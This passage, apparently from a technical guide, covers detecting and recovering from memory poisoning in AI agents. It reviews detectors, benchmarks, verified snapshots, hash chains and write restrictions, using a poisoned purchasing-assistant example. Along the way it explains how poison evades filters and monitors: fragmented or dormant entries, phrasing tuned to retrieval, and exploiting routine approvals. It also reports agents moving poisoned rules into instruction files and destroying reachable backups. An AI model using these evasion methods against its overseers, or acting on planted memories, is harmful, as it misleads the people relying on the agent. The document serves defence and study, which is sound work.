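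That is a better result than the table suggests. But all 7 false alarms came from the 32 runs that included a change, so for an agent that writes in every run the rate is closer to 22%. The normal runs also came from only 20 scenarios, and the 95% interval for the overall false-alarm rate is 0 to 27%. The exact percentages in either version therefore deserve little weight. The explanation for the blind spot is better supported, because it follows from what the operating system records. Those records don't include the text, so they can't be used to tell one short note from another.

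### The content of an entry

A detector that reads the text can at least check whether a new entry contradicts information the agent already has. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., July 2026) tests how well such checks work, using a benchmark of 1,227 cases. (A different paper from May 2026 has the same name.) Each case runs the same task with a clean memory and with a poisoned one, and the agent counts as corrupted if its answer matches the attacker's target. The poison may come from a user, a tool result or another agent.

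The cases fall into three tiers. In tier 1, one record is enough to cause harm, such as a record falsely stating that the company's production service has moved to a new address. In tier 2, a false claim is spread over several records that each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In tier 3, a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end report.

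With no defence, the ten models tested gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of poisoned runs, although they answered correctly in 91% to 97% of clean ones. GPT-4o had the lowest corruption rate and the newer GPT-5 the highest, so a more recent model is not necessarily safer. People had reviewed the test cases for realism and for a clear difference between clean and poisoned behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often an attack would work on a given company's agent.

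Checks made when a record is written, such as comparing it with the existing memory, substantially reduced tier 1 attacks but did not reliably stop tiers 2 and 3. The prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tried also did worse on poison that read like legitimate content.

The limit is hard to get around for tier 2, because if every record is harmless alone, a filter that judges records one at a time must either let them all in or start rejecting ordinary information. It is less clearly unavoidable for tier 3. Gao and colleagues illustrate tier 3 with a standing instruction to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. A careful reader could question that instruction when it was written, but a check that waits for the agent to misbehave would miss it. The failure on tier 3 may therefore be partly due to the particular filters tested, and not only to when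 they run.

The purchasing assistant's false note belongs to tier 1 because it directly contradicts the rule "compare three quotes for every order". A consistency check could catch the contradiction if the rule is still in the memory. If earlier summaries have reduced the rule to "prefers good value", the check has nothing to compare the note with.

Most filters produce a score and need a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that threshold so that false alarms stay below a known rate. A detector presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses this method with 30 clean samples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

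Suppose the owner scores 30 entries that are known to be clean, with higher scores for stranger entries. The threshold is the lowest of these scores that covers at least 95% of the sample, which is the 29th of 30. If a new clean entry comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. It sets off a false alarm only in the top two places, so the probability is 2/31, or about 6.5%. For *n* clean samples and a target rate α, the general bound is

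P(false alarm) ≤ α + 1/(*n* + 1)

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 30 this gives 0.05 + 1/31, about 8.2%. With 300 samples it would be 5.3%.

This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector catches any particular amount of poison. It also holds only on average over all the samples of 30 the owner might have drawn. For any one sample, there is about an 18% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

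The larger problem is that the method needs clean data to start with. The threshold is the second-highest of the 30 scores, so two poisoned entries in the sample are enough to set it if both score high. An owner who wants to run the detector after the discovery on day 75 therefore has to draw the sample from the verified state of day 28, not from recent memory. But by day 75 the assistant's work may have changed enough that new clean entries no longer resemble the old ones, and then the bound fails too.

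### The sequence of tool calls

Many operators log an agent's tool calls, which show the order of its steps, such as searching its memory, asking for a quote and sending an email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines one sequence, in which the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends something out. The paper reports that this sequence can't work as a detector on its own, and withdraws the conclusion of an earlier version, *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*, which presented it as a promising detector.

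In the original result, a classifier trained on the sequences reached an AUC of 0.99, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time. The separation is this clean because, when a logged search of the memory is the only way to get a stored address, the agent can't send data to that address without searching first. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks across 87 scenario configurations, but acknowledges that the claim is close to true by definition.

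But every session in that comparison was poisoned, so the 0.99 measured how well the classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones. A company needs to separate attacks from ordinary work. When Leong ran harmless tasks on 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of them, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be genuine, which means at least about 25 false alarms for each real one. A simple lookup table also did as well as the classifier, because the inputs took only 22 distinct combinations.

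A rule based on recipients failed because it flagged all 129 of the legitimate external business emails in the test. A rule that required both a suspicious sequence and a suspicious recipient still flagged 45% of them.

In some systems the sequence is not even visible. Where the framework itself fetches memories and places them in the model's context, the agent makes no tool call and the log shows no retrieval. HERMES works in roughly this way, while OpenClaw uses a search tool. Leong rebuilt the MINJA attack on GPT-4.1 in both forms. The log showed a retrieval in all 80 successful attacks that went through a tool, and in none of the 141 where the framework delivered the record. (Leong treats this comparison as an indication and not a confirmed result, because the successes came from too few independent scenarios.)

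Operators can close this gap by logging the framework's retrievals as separate events, which existing telemetry standards allow. This is worth doing because it would help a later investigation, though it won't make the alarm more precise.

The purchasing assistant consults its supplier notes before almost every order, so the sequence "search memory, place order" is as common on day 10 as on day 50. After day 31, however, the assistant stops requesting quotes from other suppliers. A monitor could catch this if it kept the company's rule of three quotes per order somewhere the assistant can't write to. This check only works for rules that somebody has written down, but for those it is much more reliable than looking for unusual sequences.

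### The effect of an entry on the next action

The most direct test of a memory is to remove it and see what the agent does differently. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One is harmless but looks suspicious by the usual measures, such as unusual wording. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the leak of the user's credentials.

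DriftGuard runs such tests offline. Just before each action, it saves the state of the agent and its tools and continues from there in two versions. One keeps all the retrieved memories as they are. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove suspected harmful instructions or associations while keeping its ordinary facts. Everything else is the same, including the random seed. The system then records whether the rewriting had any of four effects:

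- the agent's next action changed, in its choice of tool, the details it passed to the tool, or the calls it made and their order
- an attack that had succeeded no longer did
- a violation disappeared
- a task that had failed now succeeded

Because agents behave somewhat randomly, DriftGuard repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote on each effect. The four results make up the memory drift score.

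These replays are far too slow for live use. If a task takes ten actions and the agent has five memories available at each, testing every memory once means replaying 5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 275 actions, not counting repeats. So DriftGuard trains a second model to predict the four effects from the task, the history so far and the retrieved memories, all of which are available before the action. The model scores each memory in a single pass. If the highest of a memory's four predicted risks exceeds a threshold, DriftGuard neutralises that memory before the agent acts.

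Pan and colleagues report that the trained model identifies harmful memories accurately and is efficient enough for a live service. This approach is the most promising of the four because it targets what the owner cares about. But the live score is a prediction based on the memory's text and context, not the result of a replay. The live model therefore works much like a content filter, although it has learned from better examples.

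The training data probably contain too few false facts written in the style of ordinary business notes. A language model rewrites memories to remove the suspected mechanism, and DriftGuard discards any comparison in which the rewrite fails to do so. The model has to identify what is wrong with a memory before it can remove the problem, and false facts in this style are the hardest kind to identify.

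Replays of one memory at a time can also mislead when several entries are involved. Gao and colleagues offer a way to measure this. Let Δᵢ be the change in the agent's answer when entry *i* is removed, Δⱼ the same for entry *j*, and Δᵢⱼ the change when both are removed. The interaction between the two is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

A changed answer counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. If two fragments do harm only together, removing either or both changes the answer, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If two entries repeat the same false claim, removing one changes nothing because the other remains. Only removing both changes the answer, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

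The second case is a problem for DriftGuard, because a test of single memories would find both copies harmless. It is probably common, since poison in MemoryDojo regularly spread into entries that the system wrote or altered later. By day 60 the purchasing assistant may hold both the original note and a summary of supplier preferences that repeats it, and neutralising the note alone would not change the assistant's behaviour. Testing pairs would help, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Five memories make ten pairs, and the 1,880 entries in the assistant's full suspect window make nearly 1.8 million.

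Tier 3 records are even harder to catch this way because their effect depends on the task. Gao and colleagues measure a record's influence once in an ordinary context and once in the context that activates it, and take the difference. An investigator who doesn't know what activates a record can only measure its influence in the ordinary context. An owner who runs a fixed set of test tasks every week has the same problem. A note that matters only at the end of the financial year will pass every test unless one of the tasks concerns that period.

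Replays are more useful for investigating an incident than for live monitoring, because an investigator has a known bad action to replay and no user waiting for an answer. A system called MemAudit uses replays this way.

### What these limits mean for the suspect window

Detection rates are too low for a detector's record to shorten the suspect window. If the filter ran every day and flagged nothing before day 50, that would not show that the memory was clean until then. In the operations workload, the file-change detector flagged 37% of one-line additions and 8% of normal changes, so an entry that it did not flag is still about two thirds as likely to be poisoned as before the test (0.63/0.92 = 0.68).

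Over the 47 days since the last clean state, such a detector would flag about 150 of the 1,880 entries by mistake. An owner who read only the flagged entries would save a lot of work but have a 63% chance of never seeing the false note. At the rates Dash and colleagues measured, PromptArmor would wrongly flag only about 19 entries, but would still miss 57.5% of notes that read like legitimate content. Running both would do better than running either alone, but how much better is unclear because short, unremarkable notes are hard for both to detect.

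Detectors are therefore useful for deciding which entries to read first. The owner can start with the flagged ones and may find the poison within an hour. If it isn't there, the other entries in the window are still suspect.

A detector that works when the agent reads a memory gives only the latest date on which the poison could have entered, but the owner needs the earliest date to set the suspect window. If DriftGuard had flagged the note on day 52, when the assistant retrieved it for an order, the owner would know that the note was in the memory by then, but not whether it had been there for one day or fifty. In MemoryDojo, Graphiti often left stored poison unretrieved, so a long gap between writing and first use is quite possible. A reliable write log could date that entry, but it would not show whether the entry was the first of its kind or derived from something older.

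The window therefore starts at the last verified state, whatever the detectors have reported since. The owner can limit its length by verifying the memory more often. If the checks work, verifying every 28 days keeps the window to at most 28 days, or 1,120 entries, and verifying weekly keeps it to at most 280 entries. Each check that misses the poison adds another full interval.

If the day 56 check only ran the usual filter over the whole store again, it would very likely miss the note for the same reason the filter missed it on day 31. To do better, the check has to use something the filter did not have, such as the signed purchasing policy or the document each entry came from.

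## How to record a verified memory state

On day 75, the owner of the purchasing assistant has to rely on a record made on day 28. If that record lacks the agent's settings or a description of how the memory was checked, the owner can't fill the gap, because the live system has since changed and is itself under suspicion.

### The procedure

1. Pause everything that writes to the memory.
2. Copy the memory and everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour, compute a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each part, and let the agent resume.
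3. Check the copy.
4. Write down who checked it, how, and what they left out.
5. Sign the hashes together with that statement.
6. Store the result where the agent can neither change nor delete it.
7. Restore it in a separate environment and run the agent on it.

Pausing the agent's sessions often doesn't stop every write to its memory. Letta's documentation for its agent memory system, *MemFS*, describes a background process that reviews recent conversations and writes what it learns into memory, and another that splits and merges files. The software for *memorywire*, an open-source format for agent memory (Munirathinam, 2026), runs a job every 60 seconds that promotes some recent entries to long-term memory and removes others. In Letta's system, an edit takes effect only when the agent commits it, so the owner should check for uncommitted edits before copying the memory.

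People may need days to check the copy, and the agent can work normally in the meantime. The suspect window starts when the copy is made, not when the check ends. If a reviewer finishes reading the day 28 copy on day 30, the entries from days 29 and 30 are still unverified.

The written statement should give enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to judge the check. "Two buyers read all 1,120 entries against version 7 of the purchasing policy but did not open the attached documents" is much more useful to an investigator than "checked, no problems", because it shows what the check could have found.

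A compromised agent can destroy any backup that its own account can reach. Chen and colleagues compared backups stored under the agent's user account with protected backups stored under a separate one. Both kinds restored the memory after ordinary corruption, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach. In a further test, protected backups restored the exact contents after each of eight attacks.

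Marking a backup read-only is not enough. In the same study, the agent's account could still delete or replace a read-only memory file, even when the administrator owned it, because the account could write to the folder. Linux's immutable flag and two of its access-control systems, AppArmor and Landlock, each blocked all six operations tested. They also block legitimate updates, which is a drawback for live memory but not for a verified state, since nobody needs to update it. Keeping the backup on a separate machine or storage account for which the agent has no credentials is better still.

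Restoring the copy once before it is needed shows whether it is complete. AWS's *Agent memory and state management* warns that teams discover gaps in their recovery arrangements during real incidents because they never tested for them. The test environment should have no access to real suppliers or payments, in case the copy is poisoned. The owner should confirm that the restored files match their hashes and then run the fixed test tasks, since the agent may fail to load even intact files.

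### What the copy has to contain

| Part | Why the owner needs it |
|---|---|
| Memory, including summaries and stored procedures | It is what the check is about |
| Instruction files | The agent reads them in every session, and poison can move into them |
| Settings | They include tool permissions and scheduled tasks |
| Search index | It determines which entries the agent retrieves |
| Model version | Another model may behave differently with the same memory |
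| Frozen baseline | Its figures describe normal behaviour for this state |
| Position in the write log | It marks where the suspect window begins |

Scheduled tasks are easy to forget when recording a memory state. Chen and colleagues count them among the things that govern an agent's later behaviour, along with its persona and its assumptions about the user. If only the notes were restored, a poisoned instruction to run a job every Monday would remain.

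People can't read the search index, which in many systems consists of long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each entry. Instead of checking it, the owner can rebuild it from the checked text, but should keep the original too, since a rebuilt index may rank entries differently. The model can be harder to preserve, because a provider may withdraw it. The owner should therefore save the agent's answers to the test tasks, so that they can at least be compared with a later model's answers.

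All of these parts must come from the same moment. Suppose the owner copies the instruction files at noon and the memory at 12:05. In between, the agent moves a poisoned rule from its memory into an instruction file, as GPT-5.2 did in one of the trials by Gadgil and colleagues. Neither copy contains the rule, so both pass the check, although the live agent still has it.

A mismatch with the write log is just as harmful. If the memory copy includes the first 1,120 changes but the owner records the log position as 1,125, five changes are missing from the copy and fall outside the suspect window, so nobody will review them. Chen and colleagues did not evaluate consistent recovery across several files, so their good results for single restorations don't show how often such mismatches occur.

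### Hashes, signatures and the write log

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The owner should hash each memory entry separately, then hash the list of those hashes. The final hash covers the whole state, and if it doesn't match in a later check, the individual hashes show which entries changed.

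Anyone who can alter the copy could also replace its hashes. A digital signature makes this detectable. The signer uses a private key to sign the list of hashes and the statement about the check, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that neither has changed. The private key must be out of the agent's reach. If a nightly script signs every copy automatically, a valid signature proves only that the script ran.

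Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the contents are true, so a signed copy from day 56 can still contain the false note.

The write log needs similar protection. It is an append-only list of every change to memory, and the software that manages the memory should write it, not the agent. Each record should include:

- a sequence number, the time, and the version of the model
- the entry's permanent ID and whether the agent created, changed or deleted it
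- the text before and after
- the session and account responsible
- the source, with a copy of the document if there was one
- the IDs of any older entries from which the new text derives

Some memory systems make it hard to record even an entry's permanent ID. Munirathinam found that Cognee's public interface for adding an entry doesn't return the ID needed to delete it later. Keeping a copy of the source matters because the supplier can quietly replace the document on its website.

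Commercial logs cover part of this list. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the reference for its hosted agent memory, each change creates a record with the type of operation, the time, a hash of the content, and the user, key or session responsible. If the agent made the change, the record identifies the session, and the investigator must search that session's history for the document that led to it. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes records that hold both the information extracted from a source and the final text after merging, so an investigator can see whether merging introduced the error.

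The operator should also log which memories the agent had retrieved before each action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, argues that a system can't support rollback, even in principle, unless it records this kind of information when it acts. *memory-blackbox*, a small open-source tool, keeps a graph that connects actions to memories and memories to their origins. A log this detailed can leak secrets. Vectorize's *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, a guide from a company that sells memory software, recommends logging only the first and last few characters of any password or key.

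A hash chain reveals later tampering with the log. Let *d*ₖ be the hash of record *k*. Each link combines it with the link before:

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *d*ₖ)

If the purchasing assistant's 40 daily entries each produce one record, the false note from day 31 is one of records 1,201 to 1,240. Altering record 1,215 would change *h*₁₂₁₅ and every link after it. But an attacker who controls the whole log could recompute those links, so the owner has to keep the latest link somewhere else. The signed state is a good place for it.

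Although the day 56 record wrongly lists the memory as clean, it is still useful because it contains *h*₂₂₄₀. With that value, the investigator can prove that nobody has altered the log of the first 56 days since the record was made, including the entry that shows how the false note arrived. To protect later entries, the operator can send the latest link to a separate system every night.

A chain can't reveal a change that never reached the log. To find one, the owner can start from the last signed copy, apply every logged change since, and compare the result with the live memory. Any difference means something changed the memory without being logged.

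### Grounds for calling a state clean

The table ranks the possible grounds from strongest to weakest. The hours are based on a guess that a reviewer needs half a minute per entry.

| Grounds | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store | Everything the agent has learned | Poison in instruction files and settings |
| Rebuild from trusted sources | Setting up the import, and losing what the agent learned elsewhere | False content in the sources, mistakes in the import |
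| Human review of every entry | 9 hours on day 28, 122 hours after a year | Entries that do harm only in combination, true statements that have lost their conditions |
| Human review of changes since the last verified state | 9 hours every 28 days | Whatever the previous reviews missed |
| Automated scan plus fixed test tasks | Computing time, and someone to read the results | False notes in an ordinary style, poison that no test task activates |

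For the purchasing assistant, the trusted sources might be the signed purchasing policy, the contracts and the company's own delivery records. An import program would turn these into entries in an empty store. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide to its hosted memory, describes how to load content into a store before any agent runs. If a language model writes the entries, a person has to check them against the originals. A rebuild removes the false note because the supplier's document isn't among the trusted sources, but the assistant may read the same document next week and save the note again. Vectorize observes that persistent poison has much less effect if the operator rebuilds the memory from a trusted source on every run. That suits an agent whose useful knowledge already exists elsewhere, but an agent that is supposed to learn would lose what it had learned.

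Human reviewers should check whether each entry is true and compare each rule with the policy that authorises it, including its limits and exceptions. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, includes a category of failure in which the agent applies a correct rule after its conditions have disappeared. For example, the company may exempt a supplier from comparison only for orders under £50. If a summary drops that limit, the buyer who reads it may not notice, because the remaining words look familiar. Another category covers untrusted memories that override a stronger source.

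An owner can estimate how well reviewers detect poisoned entries by planting false ones in a test copy, never in the live memory, and giving the copy to the reviewers. If they find 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, although with so few entries the 95% interval is about 36% to 81%. The estimate applies only to poison that resembles the planted entries.

Reviewing only the changes keeps the work manageable as the store grows. The list of changes must include deletions, such as that of the rule about three quotes. This method depends completely on the state it starts from. If the reviewer misses an entry in the month it arrives, no later review of changes will show it unless something rewrites it. Reviewers can also miss poison that is spread over several months, because they see one harmless-looking piece at a time. Short of a rebuild, only an occasional full review can fix both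 problems.

Automated checks are weakest on the entries that matter here. Munirathinam tested seven ways of cleaning a memory containing 30 poisoned entries. A method would score 1 if it removed all the poison, kept everything else and prevented the poison from coming back. The content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven. The sample is small, and Munirathinam wrote both the benchmark and the software that records those sources, but the gap is very large.

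Some entries combined a harmful instruction with a legitimate fact from a trusted source. No automatic method removed these without also destroying useful memories. Munirathinam's software sets aside suspicious entries for a person to read, but the experiment doesn't measure how well a person would judge them.

A filter also needs to run over the existing memory. Vectorize says that a new policy in its own product scans only future entries. If the purchasing assistant's owner installed such a filter on day 40, it would not scan the note from day 31.

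### How often to check, and how many records to keep

Suppose the owner makes a record every *T* days, and each check catches poison that is already present with probability *q*. If the first check after the poison's arrival catches it, the last clean record is *T* days old. If the second one does, it is 2*T* days old, and so on. The average age is

*T* × (*q* + 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 3*q*(1 − *q*)² + …) = *T*/*q*

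If a check runs every 28 days and catches half of all poison, the last truly clean record is on average 56 days old when a check finds the poison. Someone in accounts may notice the problem sooner, as happened on day 75.

The owner must also keep enough old records. If only the last *R* are available, they are all false when the poison has survived *R* checks, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*R*. For *q* = 0.5 and *R* = 5, that is about 3%.

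| Poison caught per check | Average age of last clean record | Chance that the last 5 records are all false | Records needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 days | 33% | 21 (588 days) |
| 50% | 56 days | 3% | 7 (196 days) |
| 80% | 35 days | 0.03% | 3 (84 days) |

By this arithmetic, frequent quick checks look better than rare thorough ones. Suppose a scan takes one hour of staff time and catches 20% of poison, and a full review takes ten hours and catches 80%. With ten hours every 28 days, the owner can run ten scans, with an average age of 2.8/0.2 = 14 days, or one full review, with an average age of 28/0.8 = 35 days.

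But the arithmetic holds only if each check has the same, independent chance of success, and a repeated scan tends to miss the same notes. Dormant poison, such as a note that matters only at the end of the financial year, makes this problem worse.

A small change to the assumptions shows how much this matters. Suppose one poisoned entry in five is dormant and the check never finds it, while it finds each of the others with probability 0.625. The first check still catches half of all poison, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chance of surviving five checks, however, is

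0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵ ≈ 0.21

That is 21% instead of 3%, and it never falls below 20%, however many records the owner keeps.

So the owner should vary the method. A workable plan for the purchasing assistant might be a weekly scan, a human review of changes every 28 days, and a full review every quarter by someone who didn't do the previous one. The test tasks should change too, keeping some old ones for comparison and adding some set at month-end or in another season. When deciding how many records to keep, the owner should use only the detection rate of the human reviews and treat anything the weekly scans catch as extra.

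A few records are also worth keeping much longer than the rest, such as one per quarter and the setup from before the first session. Nothing the agent has read since can have poisoned that setup.

The owner should save an extra record of the memory state before changing the model or letting the agent merge and condense its notes, because a condensed summary is harder to check than the original entries. Letta's reorganising process makes a backup first. Anthropic's equivalent writes the condensed version to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the two.

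### What current tools and products provide

*Always-On Agents* describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it surveyed. The vast majority had no way to return to a known-good state. Tools and commercial platforms now offer many of the components needed for rollback, though they use terms like "known-good" loosely.

Agent Memory Guard sits between an agent and its memory. According to OWASP's project page for version 0.2.2, it checks every read and write for injected instructions, leaked secrets, changes to protected fields, unusual sizes and rapid changes. For each kind of finding, the operator chooses whether the tool allows, censors, quarantines or blocks the entry. The tool also stores hashes of fields that should never change, such as a user's ID, records every decision, and can take snapshots and restore them. In the page's example, the program takes a snapshot labeled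 "known-good" just after writing some test entries. The programmer typed that label, so an owner who uses the tool still has to check the memory, and should confirm that the agent's own process can't alter the stored snapshots.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in a benchmark and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. With so few harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. Two of the three missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the detector allowed for. The benchmark tested injected instructions, changes to protected fields, leaked data and oversized entries. A plausible false statement about a supplier fits none of these categories, so the 92.5% detection rate is not a suitable value for *q*. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current detectors a first layer. According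 to its makers, Memgar, another open-source tool, offers signed snapshots and a way to compare them.

AWS's guidance also uses the term "last known-good state", but for the last completed stage of an interrupted task, from which the agent can resume. Such a checkpoint shows that the task was running properly, but not that the agent's memory was clean, because a poisoned agent's tasks run properly too. The guidance also recommends that checkpoints expire automatically. This is sensible for interrupted tasks, but verified states should not expire automatically.

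Anthropic's hosted memory saves a version of each note whenever it changes. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises the ability to roll back, but according to the product's guide, there is no separate restore function, so the owner fetches the old version and writes its content back. To reconstruct the whole memory as it was on day 28, the owner would have to find the right version of every note. Google's product also saves a revision at each change by default, and its rollback command works on one memory at a time, according to the announcement *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*.

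Letta keeps an agent's memory as text files in git, a version-control system. A git commit captures all the files at the same moment. Each commit's ID is a hash that depends on the files and on the previous commit, so the history is also a hash chain. But the agent itself makes the commits, and anyone with full control of the repository can rewrite its history. The owner will notice only by comparing the history with a commit ID saved elsewhere. Letta has commands for backup, restoration and export, and the export is the natural basis for a verified state because the owner can move it to separate storage. The owner may also need to save the settings and model version separately.

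Many teams already keep instruction files such as CLAUDE.md in git with their code. Lecture slides from UT Austin advise reviewing the choice of what an agent loads in every session as carefully as code. If a second person must approve each change, the approved version is a reasonable starting point for the instruction-file part of a verified state. Approval is less useful if it has become routine. For example, Munirathinam's software has an optional feature that stops asking the reviewer about a kind of change after several consistent decisions. Someone could exploit this by planting many ordinary-looking notes.

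### Retention and deletion

Automatic expiry can delete every clean snapshot before anyone notices the poisoning. If the purchasing assistant's owner keeps each nightly snapshot for 30 days, the oldest one left on day 75 is from day 45, two weeks after the false note arrived.

Anthropic guarantees to keep past versions for 30 days and always keeps the most recent ones, so a note that seldom changes may have a longer history. The record showing when the false note arrived and which session wrote it may be gone by day 75. Google's revisions also expire, and its announcement promises recovery of deleted memories for only 48 hours. An owner who follows the 28-day plan and needs seven records has to keep them for 196 days, so they need to export regularly. The write log should go back at least as far as the oldest record, because without it the owner can't tell what happened after that record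 was made.

Keeping copies this long can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. European data-protection law, for instance, gives people the right in many circumstances to have their data erased, and a verified state may contain data that someone has asked a company to erase. Erasing that data changes the copy, so the signature over the whole copy no longer matches.

Because each entry has its own hash, the owner can delete one person's entry from the copy, keep its hash in the signed list, and still verify every other entry. The hash chain also stays valid, because it uses the hashes of the log records, not their text. A hash of something short, like a phone number, can still reveal it, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to each entry before hashing it and delete that value along with the text.

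Anthropic's version history has a redaction function for deletion requests. It removes the content, path, size and hash from an old version but keeps the record of who made the change and when. During an investigation, a redacted version in the suspect window is a gap in the evidence, because someone with the necessary access could have used the same function to hide poisoned content. The owner should keep the original deletion requests separately so that an investigator can match each redaction to a request.

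Restoring an old state can also bring back data that the company has since deleted. The owner needs to keep a list of deleted entry IDs outside the memory and delete those entries again after every restoration. Keeping personal data in a separate store from the start is simpler, and it lets the supplier notes stay on file for as long as an investigation might need them.

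## How to reduce the amount of memory that needs verifying

A reviewer would need nearly 16 hours to read the 1,880 entries in the purchasing assistant's suspect window, at half a minute each. The window is that large because the assistant can write anywhere in its memory and any note it saves can affect an order. An owner who restricts both leaves an investigator much less to read.

A restriction reduces how much an investigator has to read only if it has been in force since the last verified state and software outside the model enforces it. A lock added on day 50 preserves whatever the files contained on day 50. If the assistant is merely instructed not to edit its settings, the investigator still has to check whether it did.

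### Read-only instructions and settings

The purchasing assistant doesn't need to rewrite its own rules in its daily work, so the owner can lock its instruction files and settings and edit them only by hand. An investigator can then compare the files' hashes with those from the verified state instead of reading the files. The lock also stops the assistant from copying poisoned memory into them.

To estimate how much normal work such locks would block, Chen and Di Pietro replayed the recorded file activity of their four agents against six permission levels. They checked which of the 23 attack types and which of the agents' normal changes each level would have let through.

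| What the lock covers | Attack types blocked | Normal changes allowed (average of four agents) | Operations agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Files describing the agent's persona and its user | 9% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| All instructions | 39% | 88% | 61% | 92% |
| Instructions and settings | 61% | 70% | 11% | 69% |
| The same, plus the main memory file | 70% | 56% | 9% | 31% |
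| Everything, including daily notes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and Di Pietro recommend locking instructions and settings, the strictest level that leaves at least three of the four agents usable. This stops the 14 attack types aimed at those files, which make up 61% of the researchers' list, but none of the nine aimed at memory. The 61% is a share of the attack types they listed, so it isn't an estimate of the share of real attacks a lock would stop.

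The 70% is misleadingly high because it gives each agent equal weight. The coding agent made 29 changes in all its runs, while the operations agent made 1,677, mostly to its settings. Fewer than one in five of all the changes would have gone through. A replay also can't show whether a blocked agent would have finished its task some other way. The result also depends on the locks holding, which takes more than marking the files read-only.

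An operations agent probably doesn't need to change all of its settings, though. The owner could move the few values the agent has to adjust into a separate writable file, and lock the tool permissions and scheduled tasks. Splitting the settings this way would leave the investigator with one short file to read, but the study did not test it.

### Source labels

A rule like "compare three quotes" belongs in a locked file, but most of the assistant's information about suppliers comes from the suppliers themselves. Dash and colleagues recommend that a memory system keep such outside content separate from what an authenticated user says, both when the agent writes a note and when it condenses old ones. Each entry therefore needs a label showing which channel it came through.

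One use of the label is to rank outside entries lower in searches. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, Karunanidhi's own open-source memory system. The attack used 360 plainly worded false statements, which made up 1.2% of the stored text. They cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory benchmark from 85% to 30%, and the system's content filter rejected none of them.

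Ranking by source did not help at the default setting. The source label could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because the attacker had phrased them like the expected questions. Giving the label much more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most outside content was harmless. When the correct answers themselves came from outside, the same weight pushed all of them out of the search results, and accuracy fell to 4%. The purchasing assistant also relies on outside content for its correct answer whenever it needs a supplier's current price.

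Labels are more useful for limiting what an entry can authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system in which outside content may appear in answers, marked with its source, but can't trigger a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data. Summaries and tool results inherit the lowest trust level of anything that went into them. Without that rule, the agent's paraphrase of a supplier's document would look like the agent's own knowledge. The system lifts the restriction when two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, support the value, or when the user approves that one action. Several outside documents repeating the same claim are not enough to lift it.

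In Louck's benchmark, no attack succeeded against this system on any of eight models, while attacks that disguised their source succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. The result depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system will still label that tool's output as trusted. The labels also have to come from the platform's records, not from the wording of the entry. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such records to decide what an entry may authorise.

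The purchasing assistant's false note would probably get past Louck's check. The note steers orders to a real supplier with a contract and a valid bank account, so two trusted sources would confirm the payee. Neither source confirms that the assistant may skip comparing quotes, but the check covers only the values in an action, not the reasoning that led to it. The owner would still need software that refuses any order without three quotes.

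### Approval for some writes

Anyone who has to approve 40 entries a day will soon start approving them by habit. But few of those entries change how the assistant acts, so the owner could require approval only for rules, procedures, bank details and contact addresses that come from outside content. A buyer would then have received the false note for approval on day 31, together with the supplier's document.

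*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a stricter version called VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before they are added to a frozen set. Software can also identify some of the entries that need human review. One policy in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) sets aside a new record when its numbers conflict with those in a trusted record.

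*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) moves approval from when content is written to memory to when it is used. The agent can store anything, but the model that plans and acts sees outside content only as a sealed reference. Before the model can read that content or pass it to a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a second model decides whether to allow it. Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden outside content can influence the agent only through what the gate displays, and they checked the core of the proof by computer.

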